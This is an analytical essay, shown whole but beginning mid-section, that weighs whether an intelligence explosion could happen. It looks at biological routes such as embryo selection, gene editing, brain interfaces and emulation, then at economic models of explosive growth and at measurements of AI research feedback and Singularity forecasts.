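The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing, implantation or pregnancy. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included these losses for two groups of real patients, the expected gain using 2016 scores fell from about three points to 0.39 and 0.68. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that professional organisations call selling embryo selection for intelligence premature and reckless, though scientists are divided. Nobody has yet followed selected children into adulthood, which is partly why *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, advises against routine use.

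A gain of seven points would move an average person to about the 68th percentile. That is a modest improvement in the quality of intelligence, and the child's neurons would still work at the usual speed. Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. If scientists could make eggs from skin cells and give each couple 500 embryos instead of ten, the gain with the newer score would only double, to about 14 points.

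### Generations of 25 years and of six months

Suppose every couple in a large group selects embryos, each generation gains seven points, and a generation takes 25 years. The group would gain 28 points in a century.

Shulman and Bostrom described iterated embryo selection, a way to avoid most of the waiting. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the sperm and eggs to mature, so several generations could pass before anybody was born. The table uses six months for each laboratory generation and adds 25 years for the resulting children to grow up and train.

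| Rounds of selection | Total gain in IQ points | Years until trained adults, with ordinary generations | With laboratory generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 70 | 250 | 30 |
| 20 | 140 | 500 | 35 |

If IQ followed a bell curve exactly, about one person in 650,000 would be 70 points above average. After ten rounds in the laboratory, a typical child would be at that level. A gain of 140 points has no clear meaning, because nobody is at that level to compare with.

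The laboratory could start more rounds before the first children grew up, so better batches could follow every few months. But ordinary scientists would be producing all of them. An intelligence explosion requires the improved people to improve the method themselves, and they can't start until they have grown up and learned the science. If that takes 25 years and ten laboratory rounds take five, the whole loop takes 30. Instant laboratory work would shorten it to 25 years, making the loop only 20% faster.

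No loop could take less than 25 years, so this route could not produce a finite-time singularity. An explosion in Chalmers's sense would also be difficult, because he allows decades for each main stage. Even if every 30-year loop doubled ability, reaching 100 times the starting level would take seven loops, or 210 years.

Assuming a constant seven points per round is probably also too generous. Selection can use only the variants the original donors had, and may lose some useful ones by chance. Shulman and Bostrom warned that the process would need either many donors or extra selection against the harmful effects of inbreeding. A score also becomes less accurate over many generations, because most of the variants it measures are only markers that people tend to inherit with the variants that matter.

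In one analysis of IQ in UK Biobank, the direct effects of children's genes had an unexplained correlation of about −0.59 with the effects associated with their parents' genes. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, this could mean that some of the gain would reverse in later generations, but a hidden flaw in the data is more likely.

Nobody has carried out iterated selection in people. The main technical obstacle seems to be making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated the cost at $1 million to $100 million, based on the state of the art in 2016 and 2017, and ruled the method out for the following decade.

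### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on finding a lucky embryo. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* still predicts a very small gain. A typical variant might add 0.2 IQ points, and doctors could perhaps make five safe edits in an embryo, for a total of one point. But most known variants are only markers, so the chance of having found the right one may be as low as 10%, which would cut the expected gain to a tenth of a point. Matching the seven points from embryo selection would take 35 correct edits.

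The number of edits possible in one cell could rise. In 2019, researchers raised the record from about 60 to about 2,600, though it isn't clear whether their method could safely change thousands of different variants. Synthesising an entire genome would avoid the limit on edits and could combine more favourable variants than any donor has, but it would be extremely expensive, and the child would still take years to grow up.

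Editing an adult's brain cells would remove that wait. If it worked, one round might take only as long as developing and testing a treatment, and the patient would already be a trained scientist. This would be the shortest possible loop of any biological route, but it is harder than editing an embryo because doctors would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells instead of one or a few. Some variants may have most of their effect while the brain is forming, so changing them later might achieve little. Even perfect editing would leave nerve signals about as slow as they are now.

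### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface could also improve adults. Vinge estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be much harder.

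A faster connection doesn't by itself make anyone better at solving problems. People with healthy eyes already have a channel of roughly the capacity Vinge describes, and use it whenever they look at a screen. An interface could save time searching and typing, but a large gain in the quality of intelligence would require the computer to do part of the thinking. In that case, most further progress would come from better AI, which people could also use without an implant.

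The generation time depends on which part changes. Engineers can update the software in days, while new electrodes require surgery and then practice. Vinge suggested making the connections while an embryo develops, so that the brain could grow around them, and proposed trying this in animals first. Doing this in people would bring back the 25-year wait.

### Emulating a brain

Brain emulation means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The emulation would start with the abilities of the person scanned. Copying the brain more accurately would not improve them, so Chalmers doesn't think emulation can reach superhuman intelligence without some other method.

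Making emulations faster and more numerous would be much easier. The same program would run faster on faster hardware, and an owner with enough computers could make a thousand copies of a trained scientist without having to train each one. Chalmers thinks fast emulations, or large clusters of them, might find another route to superhuman AI much sooner than we could.

Emulations could also help improve the quality of intelligence. Researchers could change part of a copy, test it, and return to the original if the change did harm. They might also learn a lot from simulated brains about how thinking works. If a redesigned brain had to grow up from infancy, a simulation running at 100 times human speed would get through 25 years in three months. Emulation is therefore the only one of these routes that could shorten childhood, provided the simulated child had a suitable world to learn in at that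 speed.

Whole-brain emulation avoids the slowness of biology by replacing the biological brain. Chalmers counts an emulation as AI, although others might call it an augmented person. Either way, the loop would depend on the same hardware and software as any other AI. His impression in 2010 was that most neuroscientists considered the popular forecasts for emulation too optimistic.

### Enhancement without an explosion

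Modest gains in human intelligence could still matter a great deal. Bostrom gives the example of a drug that makes each of the world's ten million scientists 1% more effective. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but the combined gain would equal adding about 100,000 scientists.

Small average gains also have large effects at the extremes. If everyone's IQ rose by seven points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. If 10% of children gained seven points, the number above 145 would rise by about a third.

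Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. In their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they add that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, was mainly interested in whether people would learn to make AI safe before they learned to make it powerful. It thought iterated selection might be the only method besides brain emulation that could raise human intelligence enough to change those odds substantially.

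MIRI could not tell whether making people more intelligent would raise or lower the odds of a good outcome. More intelligent people might be wiser and more likely to get safety right, though a higher IQ doesn't guarantee better judgement about what to build. They might also speed up work on powerful AI more than work on safety, which MIRI thought was harder to divide among many researchers. Both effects could be large.

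While writing his paper, Vinge gave up his hope that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI. Enhancing individuals could create what one of his reviewers called "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has also made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

Timing limits all the genetic routes that begin with an embryo. A child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. Jack Clark's forecast for an AI system that can improve itself unaided runs only to the end of 2028, when that child would be under two. If he is even roughly right, children born from selected embryos will grow up too late to influence how such systems first develop, unless people deliberately slow AI down for decades.

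## Whether smarter machines would transform technology and the economy

Good's recursion ends with machines far more intelligent than people. It doesn't determine how soon those machines would cure diseases, build power stations or raise incomes, so a Singularity needs further premises. The machines' new abilities would have to be useful outside AI research, and everything else that production depends on, including land and laws, would have to keep up.

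### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities are part of the loop in which AI improves AI. An AI that writes faster training code helps build its successor, while an AI that manages a hospital ward contributes only indirectly, by earning money for more chips. AI research could therefore accelerate even if AI's usefulness elsewhere grows no faster than before.

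Whether the acceleration spreads depends on pass-through, the percentage by which broad abilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Pass-through may shrink as AI advances. Cunningham and colleagues call its own percentage change, for each 1% gain in efficiency, a superelasticity. Broad abilities accelerate only if

feedback within AI research + superelasticity > 1

where the feedback is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements.

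Suppose the feedback is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. AI research accelerates because the feedback is above 1, but broad abilities do not, because the sum of the two numbers is only 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate has quadrupled, but pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. Broad abilities are therefore still growing, but at half their original rate, so they do not explode.

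One possible cause is a shortage of data. Today's methods might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work that offers little data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is too clean. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly include much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to other work.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

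Results in mathematics, programming and algorithm design are often easy to check. For example, developers can automatically test whether a new program runs faster than the old one, so they can let an AI try thousands of versions and reward the successes. They can't grade a business strategy or a research programme this way.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. They note that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily verified results, where AI has advanced quickly. In their first trial of open-ended research, leading AI agents wrote whole papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

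A first trial is limited evidence, and they plan to repeat it as models improve. If the gap persists, it would affect the loop as well as the economy, because AI research is itself partly open-ended. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for research returns, gives a simpler example of this gap in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert.

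### The case for explosive growth

If AI does acquire broad abilities, standard economic models predict explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define this as a rise of at least 30% in world output in one year, above any earlier peak. At that rate the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. Their three arguments for explosive growth all start from the fact that investors can build more machines but not more people. If AI could replace workers, investors could expand the supply of labour by building more machines.

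Their first argument adds this to the usual theory of research. Let *d* measure returns to scale, so that doubling all the workers, machines and buildings multiplies output by 2^*d*. Let *r* be the returns to research for the whole economy. If research effort doubles too, technology eventually improves by a factor of 2^*r*. Growth accelerates if

*d* + *r* > 1

because each doubling of inputs then more than doubles the output available for further investment. From the work of Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu take an *r* of about 0.32, so *d* has to exceed 0.68. If a second set of identical factories and workers produces as much as the first, *d* is 1, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5.

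An *r* of 0.32 would be far too low for a software intelligence explosion. The economy can still accelerate in this model, because output also pays for more workers and factories. The AI workers don't have to be smarter than people or keep getting smarter. An economic transformation could therefore happen, in principle, without an intelligence explosion.

The second argument drops technological progress altogether and asks whether AI workers would be cheap enough to multiply. In a simple model with realistic values for the American economy, growth exceeds 30% a year if

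cost of one AI worker < $150,000 · *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of income that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. A saving rate of 20% would then be just sufficient, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of bodies. Industrial robots for jobs like spot welding cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%.

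Their third argument is about a single large jump in output as AI takes over most tasks. The jump doesn't require full automation or permanently faster growth, but its size depends heavily on the tasks that remain.

### Who consumes the output

A larger workforce does not automatically make anyone richer. If a country's population and output both double, income per person stays the same. With AI workers, the extra output would go to people, who would each have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that consumption has plenty of room to grow, since raising everyone to the living standards of the wealthiest residents would multiply most countries' output many times over.

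The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of their paper, questions whether people can keep consuming more at that pace. For example, the comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than most people could afford, but he has only 24 hours a day to drive them. The critique also notes that migrants from poor countries close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. Their skills haven't changed, so the increase in their pay must come from American technology and institutions, which extra workers don't create by themselves.

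This is a good reason to doubt the second argument, which holds technology constant. It is a weaker objection to the first, in which AI workers also do research. According to the critique, the returns of 0.32 would then fall towards zero as the number of researchers grows, unless there is a major breakthrough. Nobody has measured returns for a research workforce growing that fast, so both the constant figure and the falling one are guesses.

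### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow from AI that can replace workers.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rewards for allowing it are enormous, and training keeps getting cheaper | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly 70-fold | Unlikely |
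| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth surges at the end | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output have mostly been unbiased | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Multiplying AI workers could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
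| People prefer human services | Output could still rise many times over | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not accelerate growth | None of them made labour something investors could multiply | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even if AI can do most or all tasks. Objections that are each unlikely to succeed can add up. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, because sufficiently capable AI would help to overcome all of them. They consider any estimate of the chance of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low.

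As evidence about regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect control of AI to be more like the imperfect control of nuclear weapons than the strict regulation of nuclear power. But England was trying to stop other countries from adopting a technology they wanted, so its failure is weaker evidence about governments that restrict a technology at home because they fear it.

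Physical inputs may have room to grow but still take time to expand. A country with plenty of land and sunlight may still need years to build power stations. The fastest precedent is China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would require the whole world to grow at twice China's peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible with AI's help, though they allow that growth might speed up only briefly and stop accelerating before it reaches 30%.

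### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slower growth. It treats the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, so output depends mainly on the weakest ones. Its model has the same structure as Tadepalli's model of research tasks, but the elasticity σ is lower, at 0.3, so it is harder for one task to replace another.

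Suppose machines achieve unlimited output on a share *s* of the economy, measured by its cost, and nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, were 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ were 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3.

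Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same formula in their third argument and get a hundredfold rise. They assume that machines take over 90% of tasks instead of a third, that σ is 0.5, and that workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which changes the exponent to 1 / (1 − σ). The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| Share automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
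|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Over a few months, the columns in which workers stay are more realistic, since a programmer cannot become an electrician overnight. Over decades, most people could retrain, or their children could choose other jobs. All the figures also assume unlimited output on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the American labour force.

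The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A hundredfold rise in output means average growth above 30% a year only if it takes less than about 17 and a half years. Growth can accelerate even when automation proceeds at a steady pace. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and workers move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% a year after half a century. Growth first passes 30% in the 93rd year, when only seven or eight per cent of the tasks remain.

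Jones and Tonetti agree that the explosion comes with the last weak links. Their evidence that these links matter is a reconstruction of American growth since 1950. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after that year, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would have disappeared. (With a σ of 0.1, the figure is 57%.) The weakest part of the reconstruction is its measure of which tasks businesses automated and when. Jones and Tonetti obtained this measure by asking ChatGPT, and they call it "heroic" themselves.

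They then project that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth will rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 will be 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. In that case, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, provided no task permanently needs people.

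Whether machines eventually do the last few per cent of tasks has almost no effect on economic growth over the next few decades, but it determines growth in the distant future. In the first projection, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task; otherwise it falls back to the rate at which people themselves become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

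Neither projection includes an intelligence explosion. In the faster one, machines' productivity at a typical task grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Tadepalli estimated that AI's efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and it would rise even faster in an explosion. The projections show that weak links can slow the spread of a fast-improving technology, but not how long weak links would limit machines far more intelligent than any so far.

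Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly on this point. It predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

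Some tasks may need people however capable machines become. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. The Foundation for American Innovation adds baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but customers in rich cities pay for a person to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human workers for only 5–10% of tasks. If the share were 25% and σ were a third, output could rise eightfold, but this would count as explosive growth only if it took less than eight years.

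Weak links may delay AI's benefits more than they protect people from its harms. Jones points out that damaging one link can break the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could do little for an economy short of electricians, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system.

### Experiments and institutions

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's abilities. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and the risks to patients.

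Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. Instant discovery would bring it to patients after seven years instead of ten. Testing would still delay each drug, but it wouldn't necessarily limit how many drugs arrive. If AI discovered a thousand good drugs at once, they could all be tested at the same time, given enough patients, doctors and money, and medicine might change very suddenly seven years later. Trials slow progress more when each discovery depends on the results of the last, or when there are too few patients to test many drugs together.

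Kapoor and colleagues also think these delays could be reduced. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and how regulators could work faster without becoming careless. They think people neglect these questions when they either expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle or treat existing institutions as fixed. One example they give of a working technology held up by the need for permission is self-driving cars, which still face resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

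Their article announces a research programme and doesn't estimate how long institutions would delay anything. Institutions would also have to be slow almost everywhere to delay the transformation of the world economy. Suppose a country with 4% of world output allows rapid automation and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After ten years it produces 30% of the world's output, and after twenty years 81%. Other governments would be under heavy pressure to copy it long before then. But the country could grow this fast only if it obtained enough chips, energy and raw materials, some of which its neighbours might control.

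### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of such a transformation in American data. He defined an economic Singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his model, a Singularity depends on whether information technology can easily replace other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. If it is, producers rely more and more on the input that improves fastest, and that input also helps to produce more of itself.

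In his main example, labour is constant, the elasticity is 1.25, and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Little seems to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes enormous. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this example. Economic growth can accelerate even if technology improves at a steady percentage rate.

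Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. In data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012, he found a slight shift in the opposite direction, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share of spending rose. A shift towards goods that are getting cheaper could speed up growth without making it unlimited, so the more important tests concern production.

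| Prediction | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Earlier studies and recent figures | Ambiguous: too close to 1 to tell |
| Productivity growth rises | United States, 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | United States, 1948–2015 | Positive, but the share would reach 80% only around 2100 |
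| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Private capital, 1960–2012 | Positive, but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Poor statistics hide gains from computers, which appear as productivity growth in other industries | Industries outside information technology, to 2014 | Negative: no broad acceleration |

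The 80% in the third row is the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. He concluded that the Singularity was not near. In the published version (Nordhaus, 2021), he also looked at wage growth, which should accelerate if a Singularity is approaching, and the price of capital, which should fall steeply. According to a forum discussion of that version, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, wage growth was slowing and capital other than computers was getting cheaper only gradually.

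These tests are good evidence that no economic Singularity was under way by the mid-2010s. They are much weaker evidence about what comes later, because they extend trends from a period when computers could do few of the tasks that people do. The elasticity is likely to change if AI learns those tasks. An intelligence explosion that began inside a few companies might not appear in any of these series until it was well advanced.

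Newer figures for capital's share of income fit his projection. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023 for American private business. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120. But their model makes the test less useful, because it shows that a stable share would not rule out an acceleration. In one of their scenarios, growth accelerates for more than a century while capital's share stays close to 37%. Automation gives capital more tasks, but cheaper machines reduce what each task costs, and the two effects can cancel out.

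Investment in AI looks faster than Nordhaus's slow trends. Cunningham and colleagues report that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But their figure measures computing power, while Nordhaus's fifth test measures the value of the equipment, and the two can diverge widely. In the last years of his data, computers and similar equipment became a smaller share of the capital stock even as they became far more powerful.

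### Growth over the long run

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that economic growth rates have risen roughly 30-fold since the beginning of agriculture. They explain this with a theory taken partly from the economist Michael Kremer. When food limited the population, better technology supported more people, who had more ideas, which supported still more people. This feedback loop began to fail around 1900, as richer families stopped having more children. AI workers might restore it, because their number could grow with output.

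In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, machine intelligence raises economic growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%, close to the rate at which computers were improving. The result is calculated from assumptions about machines, so it doesn't add historical evidence.

The growth rate has risen tenfold before, but over thousands of years, and figures for the distant past are so unreliable that economists dispute whether growth accelerated smoothly. Von Foerster's population forecast, which relied on the same feedback, failed when birth rates fell. Some economists think institutions mattered more than population in making growth take off. If they are right, multiplying artificial workers would speed up growth less than Kremer's theory suggests.

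## What evidence would count against the thesis, and what has been measured

Von Foerster's population forecast was easy to test because it named a year. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion also named years that have now passed. I. J. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the young Yudkowsky expected a Singularity by 2021. Vinge's forecast extends to 2030 and is still open.

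### What a missed date refutes

Besides giving a date, Good claimed that an explosion would follow once people had built the machine. Nobody built it, so the date was wrong, but that isn't evidence against the second claim, which hasn't been tested.

El Louadi (2025) gives the delay more weight, arguing in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people should be more sceptical because nobody has observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement in any AI system in the sixty years since Good. How much more sceptical depends on how likely an explosion was by now if Good was right. Suppose someone gave Good's mechanism a 50% chance of being real and, if it was real, gave an explosion a 40% chance of happening by 2025. The absence of an explosion should lower her 50% to about 38%. Replacing the 40% with 5% would lower it only to about 49%.

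El Louadi also proposes a better test, which doesn't depend on dates. If AI were automating its own improvement, each gain should take less human effort and computation than the last. He finds that each gain takes more. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as the best models approached that limit. The test is sound, but it needs a measure on which the best models are still far from the maximum score.

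A forecast is easier to test if it also predicts what will happen before the main event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes a forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 for lacking such intermediate predictions, and gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year, did include them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's final year would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, the figure was closer to 75%.

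### Why a few years of data can't settle the strict sense

A Singularity in the strict sense is harder to test, because it depends on how growth behaves at every level of ability up to infinity, and measurements cover only a finite range. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that, without strong assumptions about the growth rule, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

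Suppose ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate per year equal to its square. It reaches 100 on day 362. If the rule continues to hold, ability becomes infinite less than four days later. If growth instead turns exponential at 100, keeping the percentage rate it has then, ability never becomes infinite. Measurements taken below 100 could not show which of these would happen.

A slowdown could also mislead a sceptic. Suppose ability grows at a rate proportional to its square root and takes 18 years to rise from 1 to 100. Its percentage growth rate would fall throughout, so the sceptic would have 18 years of good data pointing away from an explosion. But if a new method then made ability grow in proportion to its square, starting from the same pace, ability would become infinite ten years later.

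Ord still counts measured feedback above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and feedback below it as evidence against, though he considers both limited. He suggests also looking at whether the feedback is getting stronger and how far the generation time can fall. Rough measurements also make it hard to judge feedback near the threshold. Tadepalli's 95% range for efficiency returns ran from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes both progress that quickly dies out and progress that accelerates sharply.

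The moderate sense is easier to test because it requires only a finite level of ability within a few decades, but researchers still have to extrapolate from today's systems to much better ones.

### Observations that would count against each condition

The table lists observations that would count against the thesis and shows whether each would rule out only a Singularity in the strict sense or also an intelligence explosion in the moderate sense.

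| Condition | What would count against it | Strict sense | Moderate sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research stay high | With compute and staff fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Defeated if this continues | Defeated only if returns are far below the threshold |
| Rounds keep getting shorter | Training, testing or manufacturing times stop falling | Defeated | Survives unless rounds are long and gains small |
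| AI takes over the research | A large share of research tasks still needs people after several generations of better models | Defeated | Probably defeated |
| Efficiency keeps rising | A fixed task needs as much compute as it did a year earlier | Defeated for software alone | Defeated for software alone, though better chips might continue the process slowly |
| Gains are general | Results improve on checkable tasks but not on open-ended ones | Defeated, even if one test score goes to infinity | Defeated if the gap lasts |

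A minimum generation time would be the weakest evidence against the thesis. It would rule out infinite ability in a finite time, but ability could still grow a hundredfold in a few years. A lasting need for human researchers would be much stronger evidence, because it would limit how much AI could accelerate research.

Falling returns are normal while people do most of the research, so they are weak evidence against the thesis. They would be much stronger evidence after AI had taken over the research, with ever more artificial researchers running on the same computers. A stall of a few months would mean little in either case, since progress might come in spurts.

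### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback at about 9% more research productivity per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, short of their 15% threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation behind the 15% multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research productivity per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources used to develop them had both grown about threefold a year. From past models, they estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. With returns of 1, each further improvement of that size takes about 15% more research than the last. If a model with one more point makes research 15%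 more productive, the next point takes as long as the last one did. If the productivity gain is larger, the next point takes less time.

One point roughly equals the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. So the feedback would be strong enough if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The 9% comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

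Several assumptions could change the comparison:

| If instead | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Labour makes up only a third of research input | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 19% | 15% |
| Returns to research are 1.75 | 9% | 9% |

The second row uses Ho and Whitfill's weights for labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the feedback was too weak on average. The third row concerns the present, when Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold could therefore have been crossed recently without this showing in an average that begins in early 2025.

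Returns to research may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, returns have fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

### Output, researcher speed and the pace of progress

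The impressive figures AI companies publish about their own use of AI measure different things. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 22 hours, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. If labour makes up a third of research input and compute doesn't change, AI progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

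Most of the largest figures measure output. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter that amount was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

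If both figures count code the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Nobody has reported a comparable rise in the pace of AI progress, so much of the extra code must be worth less than what engineers wrote before.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher who works on these measurements, argues that an eightfold rise in code means researchers now write more code for each hour of other work. If they had spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of it as before, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. In a discussion of his argument, one participant described a product development team that could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

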